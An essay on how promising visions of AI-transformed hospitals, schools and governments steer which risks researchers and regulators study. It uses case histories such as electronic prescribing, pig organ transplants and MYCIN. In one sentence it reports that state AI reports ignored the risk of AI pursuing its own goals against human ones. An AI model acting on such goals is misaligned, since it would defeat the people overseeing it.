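# How Visions of AI-Transformed Institutions Shape Which Risks Get Attention

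## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Companies, governments and academics regularly publish accounts of hospitals, schools, courts, laboratories and public offices improved by artificial intelligence (AI). Sociologists have studied such accounts, for AI and earlier technologies, since the 1990s. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002, lists the role of promises in setting agendas among its main interests. Some of these scholars hold that such accounts also influence which dangers researchers study and legislators regulate, and which ones nobody looks for.

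Electronic health records, an older and simpler technology, provide an example. In *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?*, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the United States could save more than $81 billion a year by adopting them. They also estimated that software in which doctors type their prescriptions could prevent about 200,000 harmful drug events a year in hospitals. Earlier that year, in *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues had reported that such software also makes some errors more likely, and that few researchers had looked for them. Hillestad and colleagues cited this study in an endnote, but they assumed that a carefully redesigned system would not have the problem and left those errors out of their estimate.

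### Visions, failures and attention

A *promissory vision* is a public account of a desirable future that a technology will bring, which its author uses to win money, support or rules today. The idea comes from Brown and Michael's *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003). They urge scholars to look "at" the future rather than "into" it, by studying how people use forecasts now to raise funds, coordinate work and manage uncertainty. They add that many futures once announced with enthusiasm never arrived. A vision's effects therefore need to be studied separately from its accuracy.

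An *AI-enabled institution* is an organisation, such as a hospital, school, court or ministry, that does its core work with AI or whose leaders promise that it will. Official usage is similar. According to the National Health Service's *10-Year Health Plan and Life Sciences Sector Plan*, the British government's health plan of July 2025 aims to make the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world.

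A *failure mode* is a specific way in which a system, or the organisation using it, goes wrong. The definition includes organisations because a hospital can fail even when its model works as designed. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) studied the reports of 18 committees that US states had set up to examine AI. The health risks it found in them include incorrect diagnosis, which is a fault in the system, and a lack of human oversight, which is a fault in the hospital.

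*Risk attention* is the share of papers, funding, rules or public concern that a risk receives. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, measured it by searching the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025, they found 10 on threats to users' thinking or mental health. That small share does not by itself show that the risk deserves more attention.

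It also matters who is speaking. *Vendor visions* come from firms that sell AI and want capital, staff and a say in how others govern them. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) analyses two examples from late 2024, essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Amodei's essay imagined the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Neither essay announced a product, but on Barkett's reading each presents its author's firm as indispensable to the future it describes.

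*Policy visions* come from governments, which want growth, better services and public trust. Of the 18 state reports, fifteen gave responsible governance as a reason for the committee's work, eleven gave economic growth, and ten gave improvements to government operations. *Academic visions* come from researchers, who want grants, readers and influence. The categories overlap. The health records forecast is an academic vision, but Cerner, General Electric and three other companies sponsored it.

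### Three links

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes a strong version of the claim about visions. It argues that promises of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, narrow political debate by making one future look unavoidable and resistance look futile. An argument of this sort combines the claims that a vision shapes an agenda, that the agenda neglects certain failures, and that the neglect has consequences. Some of these claims could be true without the others.

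A vision shapes an agenda if it leads funders, researchers or officials to do something they would not otherwise have done. One proposed route is the promise-requirement cycle, in which an accepted promise becomes a task that others expect researchers, firms and officials to carry out. Scholars often call visions *performative*, which Nerlich (2017) explains as meaning that people who portray a future in a certain way start doing things, such as investing, that help bring it about.

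Ortmann, in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, distinguishes a weaker sense of performativity, in which a statement has any effect at all, from a stronger one, in which it changes the thing it describes and so becomes truer or falser. For example, an epidemiologist who announces that an infection is spreading may cause people to stay at home, which may stop the spread. The claim about agendas needs only the weaker sense, because a forecast of savings can move a legislature even if the savings never come.

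In *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, objected to the assumptions behind the health records forecast and, perhaps more, to how people had used the forecast's figure in the policy debate. This is good evidence that the forecast reached lawmakers, but much weaker evidence that they would have acted differently without it.

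The claim about neglect is hard to test because it needs a baseline. An agenda neglects a failure only if it gives that failure less attention than it ought to get, and the choice of comparison can decide the result. Migineishvili and colleagues tried two comparisons. They scored each state report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed the benefits of AI in each of nine areas, and did the same for the risks. Benefits scored higher overall. For government services, benefits scored 30 out of a possible 36 points and risks scored 21. No report mentioned a risk for agriculture.

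They also compared the reports with a repository of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 research documents. None of the reports addressed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, which 48% of the documents discuss. Misinformation appeared about equally often in both (44% of reports, 46% of documents). The researchers concede that the comparison is uneven, because they chose the repository for its focus on classifying risks, while committee reports serve other purposes. The committees may have left out farming risks because they found few worth mentioning.

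Chalkidis and Søgaard use yet another baseline, comparing the conference papers with public worry about AI and with studies that link heavy reliance on AI to cognitive decline and addiction. A risk could easily count as neglected by their measure but not by the repository's.

A risk can be neglected without anyone being harmed. Engineers sometimes repair a fault before anyone writes a paper about it, staff work around bad software, and some risks never materialise. The forecasters were guessing when they assumed that redesign would remove the prescribing errors, but they could have been right. To show that neglect caused harm, an investigator has to find people the failure hurt and give some reason to think that earlier attention would have spared them.

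### Rival explanations

Attention to risks can be uneven for reasons unrelated to visions, the simplest being that people study what has already gone wrong. Chalkidis and Søgaard observe that AI developers have long worked on factual accuracy because their systems are known to make things up. If papers and laws multiply after accidents, and not after new visions are published, accidents are the better explanation.

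Researchers also prefer problems they can make progress on. A program can learn to detect abusive sentences from labelled examples, but the loss of a skill develops over many conversations, and nobody can spot it in any one of them. Academics who need to publish therefore have an obvious reason to study abusive language.

Existing law has a similar effect on companies. A firm that breaks discrimination law risks fines or exclusion from a market, so it tests for discrimination. It has no such reason to test whether its customers are forgetting how to write.

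The hardest rival explanation to exclude is commercial interest that would exist without any vision. Barkett describes how a sceptic would read the two chief executives' essays as ordinary signals from firms whose interests were already fixed, with talk of inevitability keeping the company's valuation up and humanitarian language keeping regulators calm. Barkett replies that the essays help create the role of authorised steward of humanity's future, then appear to express the interests of that role. Barkett may be right, but two essays cannot show it, because the sceptic can accept every quotation in the analysis and keep the commercial explanation. Commercial interest can also influence university research. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that academics follow industry's choice of topics because industry has the money, the computers and much of the talent.

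Most of this list comes from Chalkidis and Søgaard, who say it relies heavily on their own perception. They did not test the factors against one another. Visions are not among the five factors they name, although elsewhere they acknowledge that narratives in national AI strategies influence policy.

A further complication is that gloomy accounts of the future compete for the same attention. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare a text warning that AI could wipe out humanity, a manifesto for unrestrained technological growth, and a research institute's statement on AI's current harms to marginalised communities. They argue that all three kinds of narrative narrow the options policymakers consider. If they are right, a risk may be neglected because a more frightening one displaced it, and someone who read only the optimistic documents would wrongly blame those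 documents for the neglect.

These explanations predict different things. If tractability determines which risks get attention, researchers should neglect risks that are hard to measure, whether or not those risks undermine a promise. If law determines it, attention should jump when a statute passes. If visions determine it, the neglected failures should tend to be those that would reduce the promised benefit, as the prescribing errors would have reduced the promised gain in safety. Attention should also differ between places that use the same technology under different visions. Even then, the effect of a vision would be hard to separate from that of commercial interest, because a firm may publish a vision to pursue its interest. The question would be whether the firm would have got what it wanted without the vision.

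### What each kind of evidence can settle

No single kind of evidence covers all three links. Theory can describe how a promise could become an agenda, so an investigator knows what to look for, but it cannot show that this happened in any particular case. A case history can establish the order of events and who invoked which promise, and sometimes it follows a field long enough to record the damage, but there is no second history without the promise to compare it with. A forecast records what its makers counted and what they assumed away, but later events seldom refute a conditional forecast, which estimates what would happen if stated conditions held. Document analysis can establish that a vision omits a failure but not how its audience responded, as Barkett acknowledges, and small samples weaken it further (Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one text to represent each camp).

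Counts can measure neglect across thousands of papers or laws once researchers set a baseline, but they cannot explain it, and keyword searches miss authors who used other words. Field studies observe failures as they happen in working hospitals and offices, so they provide the best evidence about consequences, but they rarely trace a failure back to anyone's vision. Experiments can isolate the effect of reading a vision by randomly assigning who reads it, but volunteers' questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how a ministry would spend its budget.

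### Being right about capability

A vision can be right about what AI will be able to do and still omit risks. Critics often treat exaggeration and omission as one problem. In *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence*, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2024) complained that promoters exaggerated AI's capabilities and left out side effects, unclear implementation costs and the continuing expense of maintaining data. Their doubts about capability now look wrong, but their complaint about omissions does not depend on those doubts.

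Mathematics provided a clear case in September 2026. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. Later that week, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in the subject, issued a declaration against the AI companies' approach. They objected that mass-producing proofs with AI endangers the human understanding that mathematics exists to advance. One of them, Terence Tao, had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before.

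Other mathematicians disagreed. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the standard of mathematical understanding has changed before, with symbolic calculation and then with computer-assisted proof. He wrote that it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, but that this is already true of some human proofs. Nguyen's employer has a stake in the answer, but the two sides still disagree about whether the medallists have identified a failure at all, which counting papers will not settle.

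## Theory: how promises about technology become agendas

Many accounts of how promises become agendas go back to Van Lente's (1993) *Promising technology*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Van Lente argued that people convert promises into requirements, so that what engineers say they could do becomes what others expect them to do. He followed this conversion, which scholars now call the *promise-requirement cycle*, through a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. The cycle is one of the basic ideas in the *sociology of expectations*, the study of how statements about a technology's future affect the present. Van Lente later co-wrote a journal editorial introducing the field, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues,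 2006).

### From promise to duty

The cycle starts when someone makes a promise and ties it to a problem. *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* (Joly, 2010) sums up the pattern as "You have a problem and I have the solution". In the 1980s, promoters of genetically modified crops offered them as the answer to world hunger. To be believed, molecular biologists also had to present the competing approach, conventional plant breeding, as an old technology with little potential left.

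Other people then have to take a position. A company may doubt a rival's promise, but ignoring it could be expensive if the rival is right. A promise can have this effect even if nobody believes it, as long as each party expects the others to act on it. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) describes European officials in this situation after the United States launched its nanotechnology initiative in 2001. Many scientists thought the claims implausible, but the officials saw no option but to fund the field too, to stay competitive.

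If enough people respond, a shared agenda forms. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes how a vague picture of a possible world gives way to specific functions that the technology must perform. Those functions define a protected space, in which a project has money and time before it has results. Van Lente's example was membranes, thin films that let some substances through and hold others back. He described the rise of membrane technology as the growth of a social world around the promise of a possible technology. In a 1998 paper with Arie Rip, his thesis supervisor, he argued that the name came first and researchers did the work to give it content afterwards.

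Once people accept the money, the promise becomes a duty. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, describes mutually binding obligations among innovators, investors, consumers and regulators, who must each play a part for the promise to come true. The researchers' results may be far from what they promised, but according to Audétat, they only have to convince funders to pay for another round. The gap may narrow over several rounds, although Borup and Konrad add that it does not always.

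### Pig organs and the memory of old promises

Brown and Michael developed much of their theory by studying xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. In the early 1990s, new methods of gene transfer revived the idea, which most researchers had abandoned. If pigs carried some of the genetic markers of the human immune system, a patient's body might accept a pig's heart or kidney. One British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. The debate focused mainly on the risks that a patient's body would reject the organ or that an animal disease would spread to people.

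By the time Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives, the excitement about transplanting animal organs into people had gone. They distinguish two ways people used their memory of it. "Retrospecting prospects" means recalling how the future once looked, and the interviewees mostly agreed that the early hopes had been naive. "Prospecting retrospects" means using that memory to argue about what will happen next, and on this they disagreed. A kidney surgeon used the disappointment to make stem cells look safer, arguing that they would meet fewer obstacles because putting a pig's kidney into a human being goes against basic biology. A researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, known for its work on cloning, used it to warn against stem cells, expecting them to meet the same obstacles because scientists who need money are under pressure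 to exaggerate.

The interviews also give a little direct evidence that a promise can shape what a regulator is equipped to notice. An official explained that the regulatory committee included a transplant surgeon because everyone expected transplants of whole organs, and that it had no neurologists or neurosurgeons. Yet researchers were also interested in grafting animal cells into the nervous system. If those grafts had carried their own danger, the committee would have been poorly placed to recognise it. This is one official's recollection, and it does not show that the committee missed anything.

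Another member of the body that oversaw the field told the researchers that people often underplayed the harm to laboratory monkeys and grossly overestimated the benefits. Brown borrows van Lente's explanation that as doubts grow, a technology's advocates have to work harder to keep up the optimism, until the effort becomes too great and support collapses. In this case, the drug company Novartis withdrew its money from the British firm Imutran almost overnight, just as leaks suggested that negative findings had been concealed. If van Lente is right, outsiders hear least about a technology's problems shortly before support for it collapses.

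### Certainty and distance

Brown and Michael explain why some people doubted and others did not by using the *certainty trough*, an idea from Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance. Uncertainty is high among the people who do the experiments, because they know how messy the work was. It is also high among those furthest from the research, such as competitors and opponents, who may object on moral, economic or political grounds. It is lowest in between, among people who use the knowledge without having produced it. For an AI-enabled hospital, this middle group would include the managers who buy the software and the ministers who announce it.

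An obvious problem with the curve is that scientists often make the boldest claims. Brown and Michael reply that the same scientist is a cautious researcher at the bench and an entrepreneur in front of investors. The entrepreneur uses the researcher's findings to raise money and so belongs in the trough. *Shifting tenses* (Brown, 2006) makes the related point that policymakers and investors seldom hear the reservations people voice privately in laboratories and boardrooms.

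The reply is plausible, but it makes the idea hard to test. If a confident scientist counts as an entrepreneur and a doubtful one as a researcher, no scientist's opinion can contradict the curve. Brown and Michael also class the kidney surgeon as distant from stem-cell research, although the surgeon had done immunological work on pig organs and could easily count as close to it. They already knew the surgeon's opinion when they made that judgement. They call their interviews a small snapshot. A proper test would need to record people's distance from the research before asking what they believe.

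### National visions and firms that sell forecasts

Some visions have no single author. Jasanoff and Kim (2009), in *Containing the Atom*, introduced the term *sociotechnical imaginary* for a shared, institutionally backed vision of a good society reached through science and technology. The research proposal *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy* (Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling) describes these imaginaries as "imagined forms of social life and social order" that centre on innovative projects. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society gives President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953 as an example. Eisenhower presented a vision of peaceful nuclear power to the United Nations when the effects of radiation on the survivors of Hiroshima were becoming clear.

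Jasanoff and Kim compared visions of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as the responsible regulator of a technology that could run out of control and needed containment. South Korean officials presented nuclear power as "atoms for development". Jasanoff and Kim argue that these visions underlay very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and to the anti-nuclear movement. The danger of losing control was central to the American vision, so a vision does not always hide risk. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the visions, because South Korea was also importing the technology and had authoritarian governments during both accidents. Those differences alone might explain why the public responded differently.

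Ulrike Felt's study of high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at less extreme cold than other superconductors need, raises a similar doubt. As Audétat recounts it, newspapers in Switzerland, Germany and Austria wrote mostly about technical details in the late 1980s, while American ones wrote about technological dreams and the race with Japan. Felt explained the difference largely by funding, since American universities knew that they depended on public support. The difference in visions may therefore result from how each country paid for research.

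Other promises come from firms whose business is forecasting. Pollock and Williams, who studied industry analysts in 2010, call them promissory organisations. The best known is Gartner, which advises companies on technology and publishes a curve on which expectations rise to a peak, fall into disillusionment and then recover. Audétat, drawing on Pollock and Williams, says that the curve helps organise the market in promises that it claims to measure. The curve also places disappointment on the way to productive use, which encourages buyers to see a failure as a matter of timing. Brown and Michael found that this kind of story is circular, because people treat high hopes as the sign that a technology is young and then explain the high hopes by its youth.

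### Why some failures drop out

Most of these scholars were mainly explaining how promises gather support, but their work also implies an account of how risks get overlooked.

Once a promise has become a task, the people responsible for it ask how to carry it out, and it is no longer anyone's job to ask whether they should. Brown and Michael describe how policymakers then deal with a technology's "impacts", manage "demand" and remove "barriers" to an advance that they take as given. A problem that blocks the goal gets a name, a budget and a research team. One such problem was hyperacute rejection, in which the immune system attacks a new organ almost at once. The official who described the committee remembered thinking that once researchers got over it, the rest would be "plain sailing".

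People guided by a vision are therefore most likely to miss the failures that remain, or first appear, when the technology works. Problems that would reduce the promised benefit can still get attention. Rejection would have destroyed the benefit completely, and researchers worked on it for years. Suppose a hospital buys software to read X-rays. If the software misses tumours, its engineers have a barrier to overcome. If it rarely misses them, but the radiologists who rely on it lose the ability to catch the exceptions, the engineers have still met their specification. Managers will probably call the loss an implementation problem and order more training. But if the hospital has meanwhile cut the posts in which radiologists learned their trade, someone has to question the plan itself, and the project pays nobody to do that.

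Hillestad and colleagues likewise assumed that careful redesign would remove the errors electronic prescribing caused. Some problems can be fixed with better training or design, so calling them "implementation" problems is fair. The label becomes an evasion when people apply it before anyone has checked whether it fits.

Distance from the work adds to the effect. Nurses, clerks and engineers see a system fail, but ministers and executives, who are in the certainty trough, decide which failures deserve money. Promoters can also describe a technology differently depending on whether they are discussing its benefits or its risks. Rip observed that nanotechnology's supporters called it revolutionary in the first case and nothing very new in the second. An official who accepts both descriptions will fund the field generously and see no need for new safety research.

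Sometimes the avoidance is deliberate. In *Shifting tenses*, Brown describes a 1997 report, leaked to Greenpeace, that the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller wrote for EuropaBio, an association of biotechnology companies. The firm called environmental and health risks "communications killing fields" and advised the industry to stay off them, even when provoked, and to use symbols that inspire hope and caring. Within about a year Monsanto had adopted the slogan "Food, Health and Hope". The timing fits Brown's view that the companies took the advice, although Monsanto might have chosen such a slogan anyway.

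Promoters can even blame criticism for a technology's failure. Chiles (2013), in *If They Come We Will Build It*, found that supporters of meat grown from animal cells guaranteed success as long as expectations stayed positive and enough money and political support arrived. By that reasoning, a critic who points out a problem makes failure more likely.

Agendas also determine which research is neglected. Frickel and colleagues (2010) use the term *undone science* for research that affected people would find useful but that nobody funds or carries out. Joly describes how this neglect can become permanent. A promise succeeds only if people believe there is one best future, and alternatives that lack early support become dead options. In his example, agricultural research on genetically modified plants shut out methods based on ecology that might have brought wide benefits. Technologies improve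 with use, so the original choice looks better every year as the neglected alternative falls further behind, and nobody produces the evidence that might have shown the choice to be a mistake.

### Objections

Sociologists of expectations deliberately take no position on whether a promise is true, because people act on promises before anyone can know. Later events therefore do not undermine the theory. Brown and Michael's interviewees spoke of pig organs as a lost cause, yet in 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient, and other such operations have followed. The narrow membership of the old committee is just as interesting whether or not such transplants succeed. But the theory offers no way to judge how much attention a risk deserves. The concept of undone science partly fills this gap by using the needs of affected people as the standard, though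 an investigator still has to find out what those people would have wanted to know.

A more damaging complaint is that the theory is easy to fit to events after the fact. Audétat, who uses the promise-requirement cycle, admits that it does not always work. Some promises produce results but still lose their funding after a round or two, because they do not attract venture capital or they threaten an established business. Others keep their funding for years without delivering. He adds finance and popularity to the theory to cover these cases, but with enough additions it could explain any outcome. Scholars have also mostly studied fields in which promises plainly mattered. The best reply would be to predict which failures people will neglect and then check.

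Gloomy visions also attract money and attention. Audétat's main example is a 2013 study of 702 American occupations by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne, who estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. Headlines turned this into a prediction that computers would take 47% of all jobs by 2034. Audétat cites a count of about 200 reports on the future of work published between 2013 and 2018, two thirds of them in the last two years. He argues that the pessimism worked as a promise, because it drew investment to AI and pressed governments to produce national strategies. A calmer 2014 survey of experts, which forecast that new jobs would balance the losses, had almost no effect on the media.

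Audétat treated the forecasts as mostly fantasy, and some of that judgement now looks wrong. Frey and Osborne assumed that machines would drive cars and hold conversations, and machines now do both. Audétat's evidence also does not fully support his conclusion about attention. He did not measure press coverage, and AI was improving quickly as the reports appeared, which could also explain the attention. He dated the end of the excitement to March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona and the Cambridge Analytica scandal exposed the misuse of Facebook data in politics. Attention here seems to have followed an accident and a scandal rather than visions.

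His example is nevertheless evidence against the simple view that promoters talk of benefits and critics talk of risks. Brown argues that hype inflates both hope and fear, and Joly suggests that wider claims provoke stronger counter-claims. A defender of the theory can answer that these fears tend to rest on the same assumptions as the promise. A worker who fears losing a job to AI assumes that the AI will do the job well. That worker may be no more likely than an enthusiast to ask what happens when a welfare office installs software that works badly. Borup and Konrad had the impression that positive expectations outnumber negative ones in most fields, though they did not count them.

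The objection applies to critics too. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts promoters' claims about what a technology can do but presents the benefits as dangers. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised a similar worry about nanotechnology in 2007, arguing that ethicists who study a technology that may never exist can lend it credibility, and that they take time away from more urgent problems.

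It is hard to tell which criticisms are criti-hype. An ethicist who wrote in 2015 about people confiding in chatbots was speculating, but by 2026 the practice was ordinary. To call a warning criti-hype, a critic has to judge that the capability is unlikely to arrive, and sociologists of expectations decline to make that kind of judgement. A scholar who remains neutral about promises therefore has no grounds for scorning warnings. The remaining objection is a practical one about time and money, and it holds even when the warning is correct.

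### Predictions that evidence could contradict

If promises shape which risks people notice, some failures will persist even when a technology works as promised, and outsiders and daily users should report these before the technology's promoters and the researchers they fund do. These reports should usually come after institutions have adopted the technology. Evidence that vendors and sponsoring ministries regularly published such failures first would count strongly against the theory.

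The theory also predicts that visions will describe problems mainly as obstacles to adoption, such as poor data, untrained staff or public mistrust, and will rarely state what result would lead their writers to slow down or stop. A collection of government strategies or company essays with clear stopping conditions would count against the theory, particularly if officials later acted on those conditions.

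Counts of papers and laws allow a stricter test of whether visions shape attention. Seriousness and tractability also predict uneven attention, so the test should compare failures that are about equally serious and equally easy to measure. If visions shape attention, researchers will study failures that prevent a system from working more than failures that follow from relying on a system that works. If this difference disappears after accounting for measurability, visions add little to the explanation.

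Accidents are a useful time to compare places with different visions, as Jasanoff and Kim did for nuclear power. If the same accident raised the same concerns everywhere, in similar proportions, the accident rather than the visions would explain those concerns.

The certainty trough predicts that, within a single organisation, staff who use a system every day can name more of its failures than the managers who chose it, and that the gap narrows as the system ages and the managers learn. An investigator would have to classify each person's role before the interviews to avoid Brown and Michael's difficulty. If the managers were as doubtful as the staff, distance from the work would not explain why the failures go unreported.

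## Historical case: expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s

Expert systems were among the first commercial AI products. These programs store a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules and apply the rules to one case at a time. In the early 1980s, promoters expected them to diagnose patients, advise fighter pilots and help admirals plan battles. Enough time has passed to compare those expectations with what happened.

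Expert systems are also a fair test of the theory that promises steer attention. If it is right, the failures people overlooked should be the ones that remained even when a program gave good advice. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious infections, gave very good advice, but doctors never used it in routine care.

### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN's knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. One rule was roughly that if the organism turns purple in a Gram stain (a standard dye test for bacteria), is round, and grows in chains, then there is evidence of strength 0.7 that it is a streptococcus.

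MYCIN applied its rules by *backward chaining*, which means starting from a question and working back to the facts that would answer it. According to Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, its first rule was to work out the best therapy if the patient had an organism that required it. To find out whether the patient had such an organism, MYCIN looked for rules that could reach that conclusion, then for rules that could establish those rules' conditions. When it reached a condition that no rule could settle, such as the patient's age, it asked the doctor. If the doctor asked why it needed the information, MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply.

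Doctors are seldom certain, so the rules carried *certainty factors*, numbers from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y × (1 − x). Suppose one rule supports a diagnosis at 0.6 and another at 0.5. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 before certainty, and the second closes half of it:

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

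The order makes no difference. If a condition was uncertain, the rule contributed less, so a rule rated 0.6 whose condition had a certainty of 0.5 contributed 0.3.

The formula treats the two rules as separate evidence, but sometimes they overlap. Suppose one rule mentions a stiff neck and another mentions pain on bending the head forward. These are nearly the same finding, but a patient who had it would reach 0.8, as if there were two unrelated pieces of evidence. Anyone who added a rule therefore had to know which existing rules overlapped with it. Schwartz and colleagues argued more generally that whoever writes the rules must anticipate how each one will interact with every other.

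### The 1979 test

MYCIN's developers tested their system more carefully than almost anyone else in the field. *The Problem of Evaluation* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) describes two early studies in which specialists approved of about 75% of its advice on blood infections. The specialists knew they were judging a computer and seemed to hold it to a stricter standard than they would a human consultant. Some also complained that they could not get a feel for a patient from a printout, and wondered how the program could.

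In the next study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) hid the prescribers' identities. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult past cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, from a county hospital. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN and to eight people at Stanford: five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The eight could consult textbooks and had no time limit. The treatment the patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription for each case.

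Eight meningitis experts from other institutions then rated all ten prescriptions for every case, without knowing that one prescriber was a program. They marked each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. That produced 80 ratings per prescriber.

| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable | Cases in which most experts accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
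|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 42.5% | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first with 52 favourable ratings, but the best specialist received 50, and a gap of two means little with ten cases. The statistical test showed that the prescribers differed from one another, which is unsurprising given the student's score, but it did not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The patients' own doctors also never missed an organism, but this was partly because they gave several drugs at once. In six of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. It is fair to conclude that on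 hard cases MYCIN prescribed about as well as a good specialist, and with some restraint.

The study measured the quality of advice based on a written summary. Someone had already examined the patient, decided which findings mattered and written them down. On a ward, the doctor would have had to do this and then type the answers into a terminal, and a full consultation could take half an hour. The study could not show whether a doctor would spend that time during a night shift or follow the advice, or who would be held responsible if the patient died.

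Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the program's acceptability to doctors, effect on patients, cost and legal implications were still open questions. Buchanan and Shortliffe set out nine steps for developing an expert system. Step four tested the quality of its decisions, step five tested whether users would accept it, and step nine made firm plans for maintenance. The order is sensible, since a program should be shown to prescribe safely before anyone uses it to treat patients. But many projects got no further than informal trials at step three, and Buchanan and Shortliffe could name hardly any that had reached step four. They wrote that essentially no expert system had been formally assessed at step five.

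### What the promoters promised

Thirteen years before the expert systems boom, Schwartz (1970) predicted in *Medicine and the computer* that computers would augment the intellectual work of doctors and in some cases largely replace it. Schwartz expected medicine to look very different by 2000. The same article warned that the change would bring psychological, organisational, legal, economic and technical problems, and that the technology would be acceptable only if people considered these problems first.

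Visions of AI were promoted more forcefully in 1983, when Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and leading advocate of expert systems, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, published *The Fifth Generation*. The book was a response to a ten-year Japanese programme to build computers that reason with knowledge. The magazine COMPUTE! (1983) described it as a call to arms. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted Americans to see that their country could fall behind in a technology on which its future depended.

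Feigenbaum and McCorduck also described daily life with such machines, including robots that would end old people's loneliness by keeping them company. "The geriatric robot is wonderful", they wrote. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), singled out these robots when he reviewed the book in *The New York Review of Books*. Feigenbaum and McCorduck replied in a letter in the same magazine, calling him "the Torquemada of computing", after the Spanish inquisitor.

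Feigenbaum also made claims about existing expert systems. In *Computer Chronicles Revisited 24*, Oliva recounts a television appearance in late 1983 in which Feigenbaum praised a "spectacular program" at the University of Pittsburgh that doctors used for clinical diagnosis and that covered about 500 diseases. The description matches INTERNIST. Four years later, Schwartz and colleagues discussed INTERNIST among programs whose weaknesses ruled out practical use in consultation, and reported that few if any programs were actively advising doctors.

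The Japanese programme and the response to it shifted funding. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*, traces the effect in West Germany, where Feigenbaum had lectured in 1980 on the economic promise of expert systems. Research officials saw the Japanese initiative as a direct reason to act, and computing and electrical engineering companies also became interested. European officials later responded to the American nanotechnology initiative in the same way.

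In October 1983, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, published its own plan, *Strategic Computing*. The agency requested about $600 million over five years to build "machine intelligence" and demonstrate it in a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders of an aircraft carrier group plan battles.

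The plan opens its military argument with a radar that failed in a recent conflict. The radar's computer could follow aircraft through manoeuvres and ignore decoys. The enemy, who owned the same model, sent planes in groups of four that suddenly split in four directions. The radar tracked the middle of each group until it had lost all four planes, and engineers at home needed several days to write and deliver a correction. DARPA concluded that the armed forces needed adaptable computers, and added that an expert system's knowledge "can be changed quickly", which would make such surprises easier to handle.

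### From promise to rule count

The plan shows the promise-requirement cycle in unusual detail because its writers turned each promise into numerical requirements. Expert systems of the time averaged about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's navigation would need 6,500 rules running at 7,000 a second, and that the battle system would need about 20,000 rules. It set a target of 30,000 rules for the technology.

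The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that planners chose many of the benchmarks to suit the three applications, and that the applications helped make the programme vivid to funders who cared little about processor speeds. Promising a battle planner with 20,000 rules, for example, meant that someone had to write those rules.

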